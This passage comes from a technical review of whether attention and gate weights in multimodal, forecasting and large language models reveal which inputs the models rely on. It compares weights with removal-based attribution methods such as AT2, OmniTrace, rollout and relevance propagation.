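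The rank correlation between weights and removal effects averaged +0.70 here, and +0.40 with 360 people. By the same calculation as before, the first average is more than three standard errors above zero and the second is about two. This is the only setting in which BioSync's weights contained a detectable signal about reliance. The attention branch also accounted for a larger share of the variance in the output here than in any other setting, about half. That fits the idea that weights are more informative when fewer routes bypass them, though the datasets also differed in other ways.

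Even so, the weights differ by only 0.01. A bar chart of them would look flat, and nobody would guess from it that removing the heart data lowers AUC two and a half times as much as removing speech. The last row of the table shows that reliance depends on the model. A logistic regression cannot represent the interaction, so on the same data it relies entirely on movement and speech.

All of these comparisons between weights and removal effects use artificial data, in which the researchers chose the strength of the signals. They compared a related artificial dataset, on diabetes, with real recordings from 70 people. All five features differed less between healthy people and people with diabetes in the real recordings than in the artificial data. The real features were also more strongly correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.14 in the artificial data.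 More overlap between sources would widen the gap between how well a source predicts alone and how much worse a model performs without it.

### Gates that receive information about quality

BioSync's attention could detect a faulty sensor only from the features themselves. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues also gave the model a quality indicator for each source. In these data, each source had a 35% chance of being badly degraded for any given person, and the indicator was a slightly noisy measure of whether it was.

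Adding the indicator to the input of the attention layer did not improve the AUC, which was 0.782 with the indicator and 0.783 without it. A gate on the linear route, which multiplied each source's score by a learned function of its indicator, raised the AUC to 0.828 with the transformer branch and to 0.845 without that branch. An average of the single-source predictions, weighted by the indicator, did about as well as the higher of these, at 0.844. The researchers added the gate after their first attempt had failed, which is a reason for some caution about the improvement.

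They report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the weights of a quality-gated version and the reliability of the sensors. In one form of the gate, the weight of source m is

gₘ = 2 × logistic(γₘ + δₘqₘ)

where qₘ is the quality indicator and γₘ and δₘ are learned. If δₘ is positive, the weight must rise with the indicator, which itself is a noisy copy of the reliability. A high correlation is then mostly a consequence of the design. It confirms that training learned to use the indicator in the right direction, which the attention layer had not managed.

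Such a weight measures the sensor's condition, not the model's reliance on it. A speech sensor that works perfectly could have a gate of 1.8 and almost no influence if the coefficients for speech in the linear formula are near zero.

The same distinction applies when a source is missing. The researchers compared two ways of handling a lost source. One hides its token from the attention layer, which forces its weight to zero and divides the weight it would have had among the remaining sources. The other replaces its features with zeros, which are their averages after standardisation, and lets the attention layer compute weights as usual. When each source had a 50% chance of being lost, the AUC was 0.832 with hidden tokens and 0.833 with zeros. The AUCs differed by no more than about 0.001 at every rate of loss they tried.

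A dashboard of the first model's weights would show the weight on a missing sensor dropping to exactly zero. The second model's weights would show no such drop, but the model would perform just as well. Its missing features are filled with zeros, which already removes most of what the lost source contributed, so the weight on that source hardly matters. A weight's reaction to missing data is therefore weak evidence of how much the model used the source when it was present.

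### Variable-selection weights in forecasting

The same questions apply to forecasting models, which have many more inputs. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which predicts several future time steps at once. To forecast a shop's sales, for example, it might use the shop's location, past customer numbers and the dates of coming holidays. The model computes a weight for each variable, and Lim and colleagues present these weights as a way to identify the variables that matter most across a dataset.

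At each time step, the model turns every variable into a vector. A small network takes all these vectors together, along with information about fixed characteristics such as the location, and produces a score for each variable. Softmax turns the scores into weights v. Separate small networks process each variable's vector, and the model combines the results:

combined vector = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₘxₘ

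This design avoids part of the scale problem. The network that processes each variable ends with layer normalisation, which gives every vector the same average and spread before applying a learned adjustment. One variable can't easily have a vector a hundred times as long as another's, so a weight should be a better guide to the size of a variable's contribution than it is in HAN or BioSync. The learned adjustment can still make some vectors longer than others, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect later layers.

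Other causes remain. A variable can affect the forecast by changing the weights of other variables, because the scores depend on all the variables. The fixed characteristics also enter the model at several later points, so their influence doesn't depend only on their selection weights. The model has separate selection networks for fixed characteristics, past observations and known future inputs. The weights in each group sum to one, so a weight of 0.5 among two fixed characteristics isn't comparable to a weight of 0.1 among ten past observations.

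It is especially tempting to rank inputs by their weights when the inputs are competing versions of the same data. Suppose a hydrologist predicts a river's flow from three rainfall datasets, A, B and C, and wants to know which is best. A and B come from nearly the same measurements. Used alone, A and B each reduce the forecast error by 6 points, and C reduces it by 5. Using A and B together still reduces it by only 6, while combining C with A, B or both reduces it by 9.

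The Shapley value is one way to divide the credit among datasets. It is the improvement a dataset brings when datasets are added to the model one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

| Dataset | Improvement alone | Loss when the model is refitted without it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3.7 |

As in the earlier example of three sources with correlated errors, C is the worst source alone but the most valuable by the other measures. The model's weights could match any of these rankings or none. If the networks for A and B produce the same vectors, weights of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 on A, B and C lead to the same forecast as weights of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. A might then appear to be worth twelve times as much as B only because of the random start of training. Training the model several times would reveal this error but not which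 of the three measures the weights follow.

Comparing the weights with all three measures would take seven models, one for each combination of datasets. Using only the single-dataset models would reduce that to three, but a model would then score higher for giving C the least weight.

Lim and colleagues preferred weights to outside explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. They argue that these methods, in their usual form, ignore the order of time steps and therefore explain time series poorly. This objection is weaker for whole datasets. The hydrologist could swap entire years of rainfall in dataset A, keeping the days within each year in order, and measure how much worse the trained model's forecasts become. Storms would still build up and pass realistically, although A would now show rain on days when B and C were dry.

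## Can attention show which documents, images or sounds a large language model used?

The documents, images and sounds in a large language model's prompt are parts of one long token sequence, and every head computes attention weights over the whole sequence each time the model produces a token. The model has no gate that gives each source a weight, so anyone who wants one score per source has to calculate it from these attention weights.

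Attention-based scores should predict how much less probable the model's answer becomes when a source is removed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence as this drop in probability and distinguishes it from support. A passage can support a statement that the model would have produced from memory anyway, so a correct citation may point to a source that had no influence.

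Leave-one-out measures influence directly, but it needs one run per source, which takes a lot of computation when each second of a video is a source. The model already computes attention weights while producing its answer. Fast implementations do not store them, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues could recompute the ones they needed in less than half the time of a single run.

### From thousands of attention maps to one score

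Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, images, audio and video, has 28 layers with 28 heads each. A 100-token answer therefore comes with 78,400 sets of attention weights, and anyone analyzing them first has to choose which layers and heads to use.

In an early study, *Analysis of GraphSum's Attention Weights to Improve the Explainability of Multi-Document Summarization*, Hickmann, Lochner and colleagues (2021) examined GraphSum, a transformer that summarises several documents and computes attention over whole paragraphs. For 500 summaries from each of two datasets, they correlated the attention on each paragraph with how much wording it shared with the generated sentence. The correlation differed greatly between layers. On news articles, the correlation for two-word phrases was at most 0.20 in the first three decoder layers and 0.69 in the sixth and seventh. On Wikipedia topics, it was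 0.02 in the second layer and 0.58 in the last. Heads in the same layer mostly agreed with one another, so averaging them lost little. These correlations do not establish that GraphSum relied on the paragraphs, because shared wording only measures resemblance and they did not remove any paragraphs to see whether the summary changed.

Combining layers in a more elaborate way can make the scores worse. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports an experiment in which a language model wrote biographies from lists of facts. The prompt sentence with the most attention in the final layer had one of the two highest leave-one-out scores in 43% of cases. For attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow information back to the input, the figure was 12%. A gradient method reached 49%, and a version of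 LIME, which removes sentences as leave-one-out does, reached 76%. Rollout treats each layer's weights as a flow of information, so the mismatch between weight and contribution probably compounds from layer to layer.

The next choice is how to combine the positions within a source. Suppose a model is answering a question about a video with a written note beside it, and one generated token has these attention weights:

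| | Written note | One second of video |
|---|---|---|
| Number of positions | 5 | 200 |
| Largest weight on any position | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Average weight per position | 0.032 | 0.002 |

Peak voting credits each generated token to the source that contains its most heavily weighted position, so the note ranks first. Summing the weights puts the video first by a factor of 2.5. The sum is closer to what attention computes, but it is still only a guess at influence, since the 200 value vectors could be short or could partly cancel out.

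*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo et al., 2026) compared the two rules on 655 correctly answered questions about videos in which people had marked the relevant moments. Peak votes ranked a marked second above an unmarked one 50 to 52% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. Sums reached 60%. When votes could also go to the rest of the prompt, about 98% of them went to the text of the question.

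Attention sinks require another decision. A head may put most of its weight on the start marker, which is not a source. One can leave the remaining weights as they are or rescale them so that each head's weights on the documents sum to one. With two heads and two documents, this can reverse the ranking:

| | Start marker | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
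| Head B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Average after rescaling each head | – | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Rescaling makes head A count as much as head B, although head A is probably idle. Yan and colleagues do not rescale, and they never treat the start marker or the question as a source.

### Fitting the heads to the effects of removal

The simplest score averages the weights over all layers and heads. In earlier work, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this average nearly matched removal-based methods for some language models but was very inaccurate for others. They suspected that it mixes useful heads with irrelevant ones. When a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, answered a question about field goals from a football report, one head's largest weights were on the three distances in the answer, while two other heads' largest weights were on apparently unrelated words.

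Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head:

score(s) = θ₁A₁(s) + θ₂A₂(s) + … + θ_H A_H(s)

Here A₁(s) is the weight that head 1 puts on source s, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer, and H is the number of heads. To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, each time hiding a random half of the context tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer. They recorded the probability of the model's original sentence in each run. Starting from equal values, they then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of that sentence. This takes about 64,000 runs for each model, after which they can score a new answer without hiding any tokens.

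Correlation does not depend on scale, so a user can use the scores to predict which of two removals will lower the probability more, but not how far it will fall.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 400 new examples from each dataset. The models summarised news and answered questions from one or more documents. In one test, the researchers removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. In the other, they removed random sets of sources and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as linear models fitted separately to each answer, which need at least 32 extra runs per answer, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly.

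They also used the scores to improve answers. For 4,000 questions that each came with several passages, most of them irrelevant, they kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again. Its answers improved, and by more than when they chose passages using averaged attention or a removal-based method limited to 32 runs. Since dropping the low-scoring passages helped, some of them must have made the original answers worse.

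*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to regions of an image. It uses the average attention on a region from each of 1,152 heads to predict the effect of blocking attention to that region. The training examples include only questions that the model answered correctly, so the predictions could be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones a user wants to trace.

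### OmniTrace on video, sound and documents

Yan and colleagues designed OmniTrace to score sources without any fitting. A source is one second of audio or video, one image or one passage of text. OmniTrace averages the attention weights over all heads in the last third of the layers, then sums them over the positions in a source and the tokens of a generated sentence. It labels a source as evidence if its score is at least 1.5 times the average score of the other sources of the same type. If the scores are nearly equal, it labels none of them.

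They tested three models on 300 questions about videos, 249 about audio clips and 400 about documents, each of which came with about ten passages and five images. They kept the model's answer fixed and replaced the top-ranked sources with black frames, silence or blank tokens of the same length, so that the rest of the input stayed in place. They then measured how much the answer's log-probability per token fell, and subtracted the fall caused by hiding the same number of random sources to get what they call the lift. A lift of 0.35 means that a typical token's probability is about 30% lower than when random sources are hidden.

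The table gives the lift for two models when the experimenters hid 20% of a recording or two of the 15 passages and images. The content similarity method scores a source by how closely its content matches the generated sentence, without using the model's internals. ContextCite, an earlier method from Cohen-Wang's group, hides random halves of the context 32 times and fits a linear model to each answer.

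| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni: video | Audio | Documents | MiniCPM-o 4.5: video | Audio | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTrace, equal head weights | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.105 |
| OmniTrace, fitted head weights | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.374 | 0.067 | 0.169 | 0.432 |
| Content similarity | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.216 | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.248 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.037 | 0.189 | 0.451 |
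| ContextCite | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.389 | 0.050 | 0.193 | 0.453 |

On Qwen2.5-Omni, the version with equal head weights reaches 77 to 96% of the lift of leave-one-out, which needs 16 to 41 extra runs per question on average. The percentage depends on how much of the input is hidden. With only 10% of a video hidden, OmniTrace's lift is 0.007, compared with 0.014 for leave-one-out. For single sentences about videos, OmniTrace reaches about 60% of leave-one-out's lift. The video effects are small for every method because neighbouring seconds look similar.

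The sources OmniTrace picked mattered more than random ones on all three models and all three kinds of input. Yan and colleagues chose the settings using Qwen2.5-Omni and videos, then used them unchanged for the other models and inputs. On Qwen3-Omni, a model about four times as large, the lifts were 0.033, 0.112 and 0.316. But on MiniCPM-o with documents, OmniTrace's lift was less than a quarter of leave-one-out's and less than half of content similarity's. Someone who had checked the method on Qwen2.5-Omni and then changed models could not have seen this from the weights.

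For the fitted version, Yan and colleagues used AT2's training objective. For each training question, they hid a random set of sources 32 times, with each source having a one-half chance of being hidden. On MiniCPM-o, fitting raised the lift for documents from 0.105 to 0.432, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects on held-out document questions from 0.52 to 0.94. Across the three kinds of input, only 18 to 21% of the fitted weight, by absolute value, was in the last third of the layers. The attention patterns contained the evidence, but mostly in layers that the equal-weight version does not use. On Qwen2.5-Omni, where the chosen layers already worked well, the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.85 for documents and did not improve for video.

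On MiniCPM-o's videos, the fitted weights had 1.8 times the lift of leave-one-out, even though leave-one-out measures removal directly. Redundancy can explain this. If two one-second clips contain the same information, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. But if the experimenter hides each clip at random half the time, hiding one matters whenever the other is also hidden. A linear model fitted to these trials gives each clip half the effect of hiding both, so someone who ranks the clips by these scores will hide both.

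This comparison favours leave-one-out, ContextCite and the fitted weights, because all three learn from removing sources and hide them in the same way as the final test. The equal-weight version does not have that advantage.

### Long sources, images and human judgement

Summing attention weights favours long sources because they have more tokens. In the document questions, the rank correlation between a source's OmniTrace score and its number of tokens was 0.51. For leave-one-out scores it was only 0.09, so long sources did not matter much more than short ones. Dividing each OmniTrace score by the number of tokens overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.60, and reduced the lift from 0.348 to 0.224. With fitted head weights, the correlation was 0.08 without any division.

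The attention totals for text and images were more accurate. Images made up 74% of the source tokens in the documents and received 47% of the attention on sources. Leave-one-out, ContextCite and the fitted weights all assigned 47 or 48% of the effect to images. For whole modalities, attention matched removal effects better than BioSync's gate did, but this is one pair of averages on one dataset, and averages can match even when the weights are wrong about individual answers.

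For Qwen2.5-Omni, OmniTrace agreed with human annotators better than the two removal methods, leave-one-out and ContextCite, did. It ranked a document source that annotators had marked as evidence above an unmarked one 83% of the time, compared with 72% for leave-one-out and 74% for ContextCite. But removing the sources picked by either removal method changed the answer more than removing those picked by OmniTrace. A user who chose among the three methods by how sensible their citations looked would therefore choose the one that is worst at predicting how removing a source affects the answer.

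Asking the model for its sources is an alternative that takes little compute, but it worked poorly on Qwen2.5-Omni. The model cited a valid source in 82% of its answers about documents, 38% about audio and 31% about video. Of 120 audio answers with a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered accuracy on videos from 72% to 55%. When the model did cite sources, hiding the ones OmniTrace chose had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the cited ones for audio and 1.7 times for documents, with no difference for video. On MiniCPM-o, however, the cited passages and video seconds mattered more than those OmniTrace chose.

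### How far a calibration transfers

Attention can be usable evidence once the heads are calibrated against the effects of removing inputs, at least for models of the sizes tested here. The practical question is how often they need recalibrating.

Changing the task seems to make little difference. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients on the task they were testing and another on a general collection of instructions with accompanying texts, and the two sets performed similarly. For a model that reasons before it answers, coefficients fitted on exam problems in law, logic and mathematics also worked on football reports and opinion questions. Coefficients fitted to individual tokens worked for whole sentences too. Yan and colleagues offer less evidence because they tested their head weights on new questions from the same datasets they used for training.

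Each new model needs its own calibration, because a specific head, such as head 4 of layer 19, has no counterpart in another network. General rules about which layers to use do not transfer reliably either. The large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers for Phi-3.5-mini, but spread throughout the network for the Llama model and the reasoning model. OmniTrace worked well with the last third of the layers on the two Qwen models, but badly with them on MiniCPM-o when the inputs were documents.

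The seconds of a recording that a model appears to have used also depend partly on how the recording is divided. Yan and colleagues merged a video's one-second units into four-second units and again selected the top 20% of the recording. Half of the time covered by either selection was in both, compared with 15% for random rankings.

All of these methods need access to a model's attention weights, so outside users cannot apply them to models that companies offer only through an online service.

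### Does the order of the documents matter?

A source might receive attention because of its place in the prompt. Hickmann and colleagues found that, for most sentences in GraphSum's news summaries, the first paragraphs of each article received the most attention. News articles usually begin with the most important facts, so the model may have been responding to the content, or it may have learned to favour the opening position. Hickmann and colleagues could not tell which, and suggested shuffling the paragraphs to find out.

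Shuffling alone can't show whether a model relies more on whatever comes first or only gives it more attention, so an experimenter also has to remove the passage from each position. Suppose a passage receives 30% of the attention when it comes first and 10% when it comes last. If removing it lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.6 in first place and 0.2 in last, the model relies more on the passage when it comes first, and the weights reflect this correctly. If removing it lowers the log-probability by 0.4 in both places, the bias is only in the weights.

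In OmniTrace's document tests, the text passages always came before the images. The images' share of attention was similar to their share of the removal effect, but a different order might change either share.

Attention may also understate early sources, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The fifth passage can absorb information from the first, but not the reverse. The question usually comes after all the passages and can absorb information from every one. When an answer attends to the question, it may be picking up a document's content, but OmniTrace gives that document no credit. This could partly explain why the question won so many of the peak votes. Fitting can partly correct for these indirect routes, because hiding a document from every later token also removes what those tokens would have absorbed from it.

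### Sources that shaped an earlier sentence

A source can also influence an answer through text that the model has already written. Suppose one sentence in a prompt gives the number of apples a woman bought, and another gives the price per apple. The model first writes "She bought 12 apples", and then "She paid 36 dollars". When it writes the total, it may take the 12 from its own earlier sentence, so the prompt sentence that gave the number gets little attention even though the total depends on it.

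*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents a method, CAGE, for tracing this indirect influence. Any scoring method can supply the direct influence of each earlier sentence on each generated one. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to one. For the apples, these shares might be:

| | P1 | P2 | First generated sentence |
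|---|---|---|---|
| First generated sentence | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Second generated sentence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Judged by direct influence alone, P2 matters twice as much as P1 for the total. CAGE also passes on the 0.7 that belongs to the first generated sentence. P1 then has 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and P2 has 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. For longer answers, if A is the table of direct shares written as a square matrix, the total influence is

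A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Each power of A covers the routes with that number of steps, and the series ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

The paper tests CAGE with five scoring methods on maths problems, questions about long texts and lists of facts. Including indirect influence improved all 80 deletion scores in the main comparisons, by 16% on average for maths and 11% for the other two tasks. However, including it cannot make up for a poor measure of each direct step. The one method that used attention, multiplied by a gradient-based score, improved less than the method that removes sentences. On maths with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attention method's score fell from 0.223 to 0.218 (lower is better), while the removal method's fell from 0.195 to 0.154.

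CAGE also assumes that all influence comes from the text. Because the shares always sum to one, the prompt gets all the credit even for a sentence the model produced mostly from memory. The paper reports that dropping the normalisation or the rule against negative scores made the explanations substantially less faithful.

Indirect influence also limits the removal tests described above. Yan and colleagues hide a source but leave the earlier sentences of the answer in place. If "She bought 12 apples" is still in the answer, hiding P1 would barely change the probability of "36 dollars". This correctly measures direct reliance, but it would mislead someone checking where the 36 came from. AT2 has the same limit when it scores a single sentence, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to score the model's own reasoning steps as sources, which covers one step in the chain of influence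 from source to answer.

### What a head takes from a source, and why it attends there

Even a well-calibrated score shows only that a source mattered. A model may attend to two documents that contradict each other and follow only one of them. Removing the rejected document might then make the answer more probable. A sum of plain attention weights cannot represent this effect because the sum is never negative. In the fitted version of OmniTrace for Qwen2.5-Omni, about half of the head weights were negative. Some of those heads may counteract the sources they attend to, like the cancellers that Wang found. But a regression can also give a head a negative weight only to correct for its overlap with other heads.

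Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention helps to produce the probabilities of all possible next words, not only the one the model then picks. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model has probably attended to evidence for both, and the weights on the evidence for "dog" remain after it writes "cat". The researchers also note that attention captures only the first-order effects of removing sources, so it misses cases in which two sources matter only together.

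To find out why a head attended to a word, one has to take its score apart. The score is a dot product, so it splits into a sum whenever the two vectors do. If the vector at the current position is a sum of parts f₁, f₂, … and the vector at the source word is a sum of parts g₁, g₂, …, then, ignoring normalisation and the encoding of positions,

score = (1/√d) × sum over all pairs (a, b) of (W_Q fₐ) · (W_K g_b)

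where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the query and the key. In the football report, for example, the score for "21" might be 6. Of this, 4 could come from pairing "the question asks for a distance" with "this is a distance", and 2 from pairing "the question is about Rackers", the kicker, with "this belongs to Rackers". The length of another player's pass would get the 4 but not the 2. After softmax, "21" would have e², or about 7.4, times the weight of that other number. Someone who saw only the weights would know that the head preferred "21", but not whether it had matched the player or simply favoured small numbers.

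Splitting the value vector in the same way shows which parts of a word's representation the head copied into the output. Finding parts that mean something to a person is difficult because a network's vectors do not come with labels. Explaining how the vector for "21" came to contain "this belongs to Rackers" would also require repeating the analysis for the heads in earlier layers that put it there.

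## Can weights be corrected or trained so that they show reliance?

Researchers have tried to make the weights show reliance in two ways. Some calculate better scores from the weights of a trained model, which leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged. Others change the training to make the weights more informative, which can raise or lower accuracy. This training can also make a weight match the measure researchers use to judge it without making it a better indicator of how much the model relies on the input.

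### Tracing attention back to the input

Attention rollout corrects for mixing, the problem that a word's vector in a late layer already contains information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix W. It has a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. They then add the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, which carries each old vector forward:

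A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout, A_L … A₂A₁. To get each entry, multiply the matrix entries along each route from an input token to a position in the last layer, then add the products for all such routes.

Suppose a two-layer transformer reads a start token and the words "not good", and its classifier uses only the start token's final vector. In layer 1, the start token and "not" attend only to themselves, while "good" puts 0.8 of its weight on "not" and 0.2 on itself. If attention and the residual connection each count for half, the new vector for "good" is 0.4 "not" and 0.6 "good". In layer 2, the start token puts 0.2 of its weight on "not" and 0.8 on "good", which halve to 0.1 and 0.4.

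| | Start token | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 weights | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rollout | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

A heat-map of layer 2 gives "good" four times the weight of "not", but rollout puts "not" slightly ahead.

Rollout's result depends on how much of each vector the residual connection carries. Kobayashi and colleagues found that less than a fifth of a token's new vector in BERT comes from other tokens. If attention's share in the example is 0.2 instead of 0.5, rollout gives "not" 0.07 and "good" 0.13, which reverses their order.

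Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word symbol and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives Spearman's rho between these changes and the scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

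| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from each word to the final position. On long texts, it takes much longer to compute than rollout.

Rollout and flow both more than double the last layer's correlation, which is good evidence that they are more faithful in this model. But the raw weights in the first layer, where little mixing has happened yet, correlated almost as well, at 0.69. The gain also shrank on a small version of BERT that classifies film reviews, where the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

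In most large language models, tokens attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour early tokens in such models unless the user first adjusts for the number of tokens each position can reach. This bias may help explain why rollout did so much worse than last-layer attention in the experiment with generated biographies.

### Multiplying the weights by gradients

Rollout gives the same map whichever class a person asks about, because it contains nothing except attention weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

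Ā = mean over heads of max(0, A × ∂y/∂A)

The method then sets a table of relevance scores R to the identity matrix and updates it at every layer, replacing R with R + ĀR. For models that process text and images separately, it also keeps tables of how much image patches influence words and how much words influence image patches.

Multiplying an attention weight by the gradient of the output score with respect to that weight adds much of the information the weight lacks. If the layers after attention are linear, the product for token t is aₜ(w · vₜ), where aₜ is the attention weight, vₜ is the value vector, and w holds the parameters that turn the vector into a score. The product therefore depends on the length of the value vector and on whether it points in a direction that affects the output.

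Suppose one head puts 0.9 on "dull" with a gradient of −1 for the positive class, and another puts 0.3 on "charming" with a gradient of 2. Averaging the raw weights over the two heads gives "dull" 0.45 and "charming" 0.15. The gradient method gives "dull" 0 and "charming" 0.3 for the positive class. For the negative class, where the gradients have the opposite signs, it gives "dull" 0.45 and "charming" 0.

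However, if two heads attend to the same word and their effects cancel, as Wang found in small language models, setting negative products to zero before averaging keeps the positive effect and discards the negative one. The word then gets a high score even though its net effect through those heads is zero.

### Propagating relevance through the layers

An earlier method from the same group uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score of the predicted class and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the last layer to the first. The shares in every layer add up to the original score (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). For example, if a unit's share, called its relevance, is 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to its value, the inputs receive 2 and 1.

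*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) addresses two problems with applying this rule to transformers. First, a residual connection might add 100 and −99 to get 1. Dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion then gives 100 to one input and −99 to the other. Second, attention multiplies weights by values, and because a product depends entirely on each of its factors, the rule assigns the full relevance to both and doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares to keep them bounded and restore the total. They then multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, drop negative products and combine the layers as rollout does.

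They tested the method on an image transformer using 50,000 photographs. In one test they masked the most relevant pixels first, and in the other the least relevant. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve as the masked share rises from 10% to 90%. The last column measures how well each map overlaps with the outline of the object, using a separate set of 4,276 images.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object |
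|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| LRP without gradients | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Relevance and gradients | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The masking scores are evidence that the combined method is more faithful than raw attention, although masked photographs look unlike the training data. The overlap scores mostly measure plausibility, because a network might recognise a boat by the water around it, and a faithful map would then highlight the water. LRP without gradients did worse than raw attention on all three measures, so propagating relevance through every layer is not enough to make a map faithful. A version of the combined method that used only the last layer scored 18.01 and 52.43 on the masking tests, so most of the combined method's advantage over raw attention did not depend on combining layers.

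Early versions of LRP for transformers also skipped the feed-forward networks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, has rules for attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form that needs one backward pass. The user changes how gradients pass through those steps and multiplies the resulting gradient by the input:

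relevance = input × modified gradient

The method then treats the attention weights as only one part of the computation and scores the inputs themselves, so it replaces reading the weights more than it corrects them.

### How gradient methods compare with raw attention in language models

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, still presents the gradient and relevance methods as improvements on attention maps. The advantage is less clear in language models that generate text. Huang and Chan also tested several gradient methods while holding the amount of text equal, but they did not test rollout or AttnLRP. Higher scores are better for both sufficiency, which keeps the top tokens, and comprehensiveness, which removes them.

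| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Same, without the yes-or-no questions | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.57 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.55 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.55 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.55 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
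| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.50 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a neutral input back through the network, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own combination of attention and gradients. All gradient methods in the table beat raw attention on comprehensiveness in Llama by at least 0.11, but that lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets together, raw attention is slightly ahead. The remaining differences are small.

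Grad-ELLM replaces the softmax weights the model applied with pre-softmax scores rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, because Huang and Chan found the softmax weights too concentrated on a few tokens. This change may make the method better at predicting removal effects, but its scores no longer describe how the model averaged its value vectors. Among the corrections tested on language models, fitting a coefficient for each head to measured removal effects has stronger evidence, from the work on documents and images.

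### Training more distinct hidden states

Changing the training could remove the need for such corrections. According to Bastings and Filippova, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) noticed that an LSTM's hidden states are very similar to one another and added a training objective that makes them more diverse. Removing highly weighted states flipped decisions more easily in the resulting networks than in ordinary ones.

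This is because the weights have more effect on a weighted average when the states differ more. If two states have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 5 and 5.1, removing the first changes the average by only 0.09. If the values are 2 and 8, removing it changes the average by 5.4.

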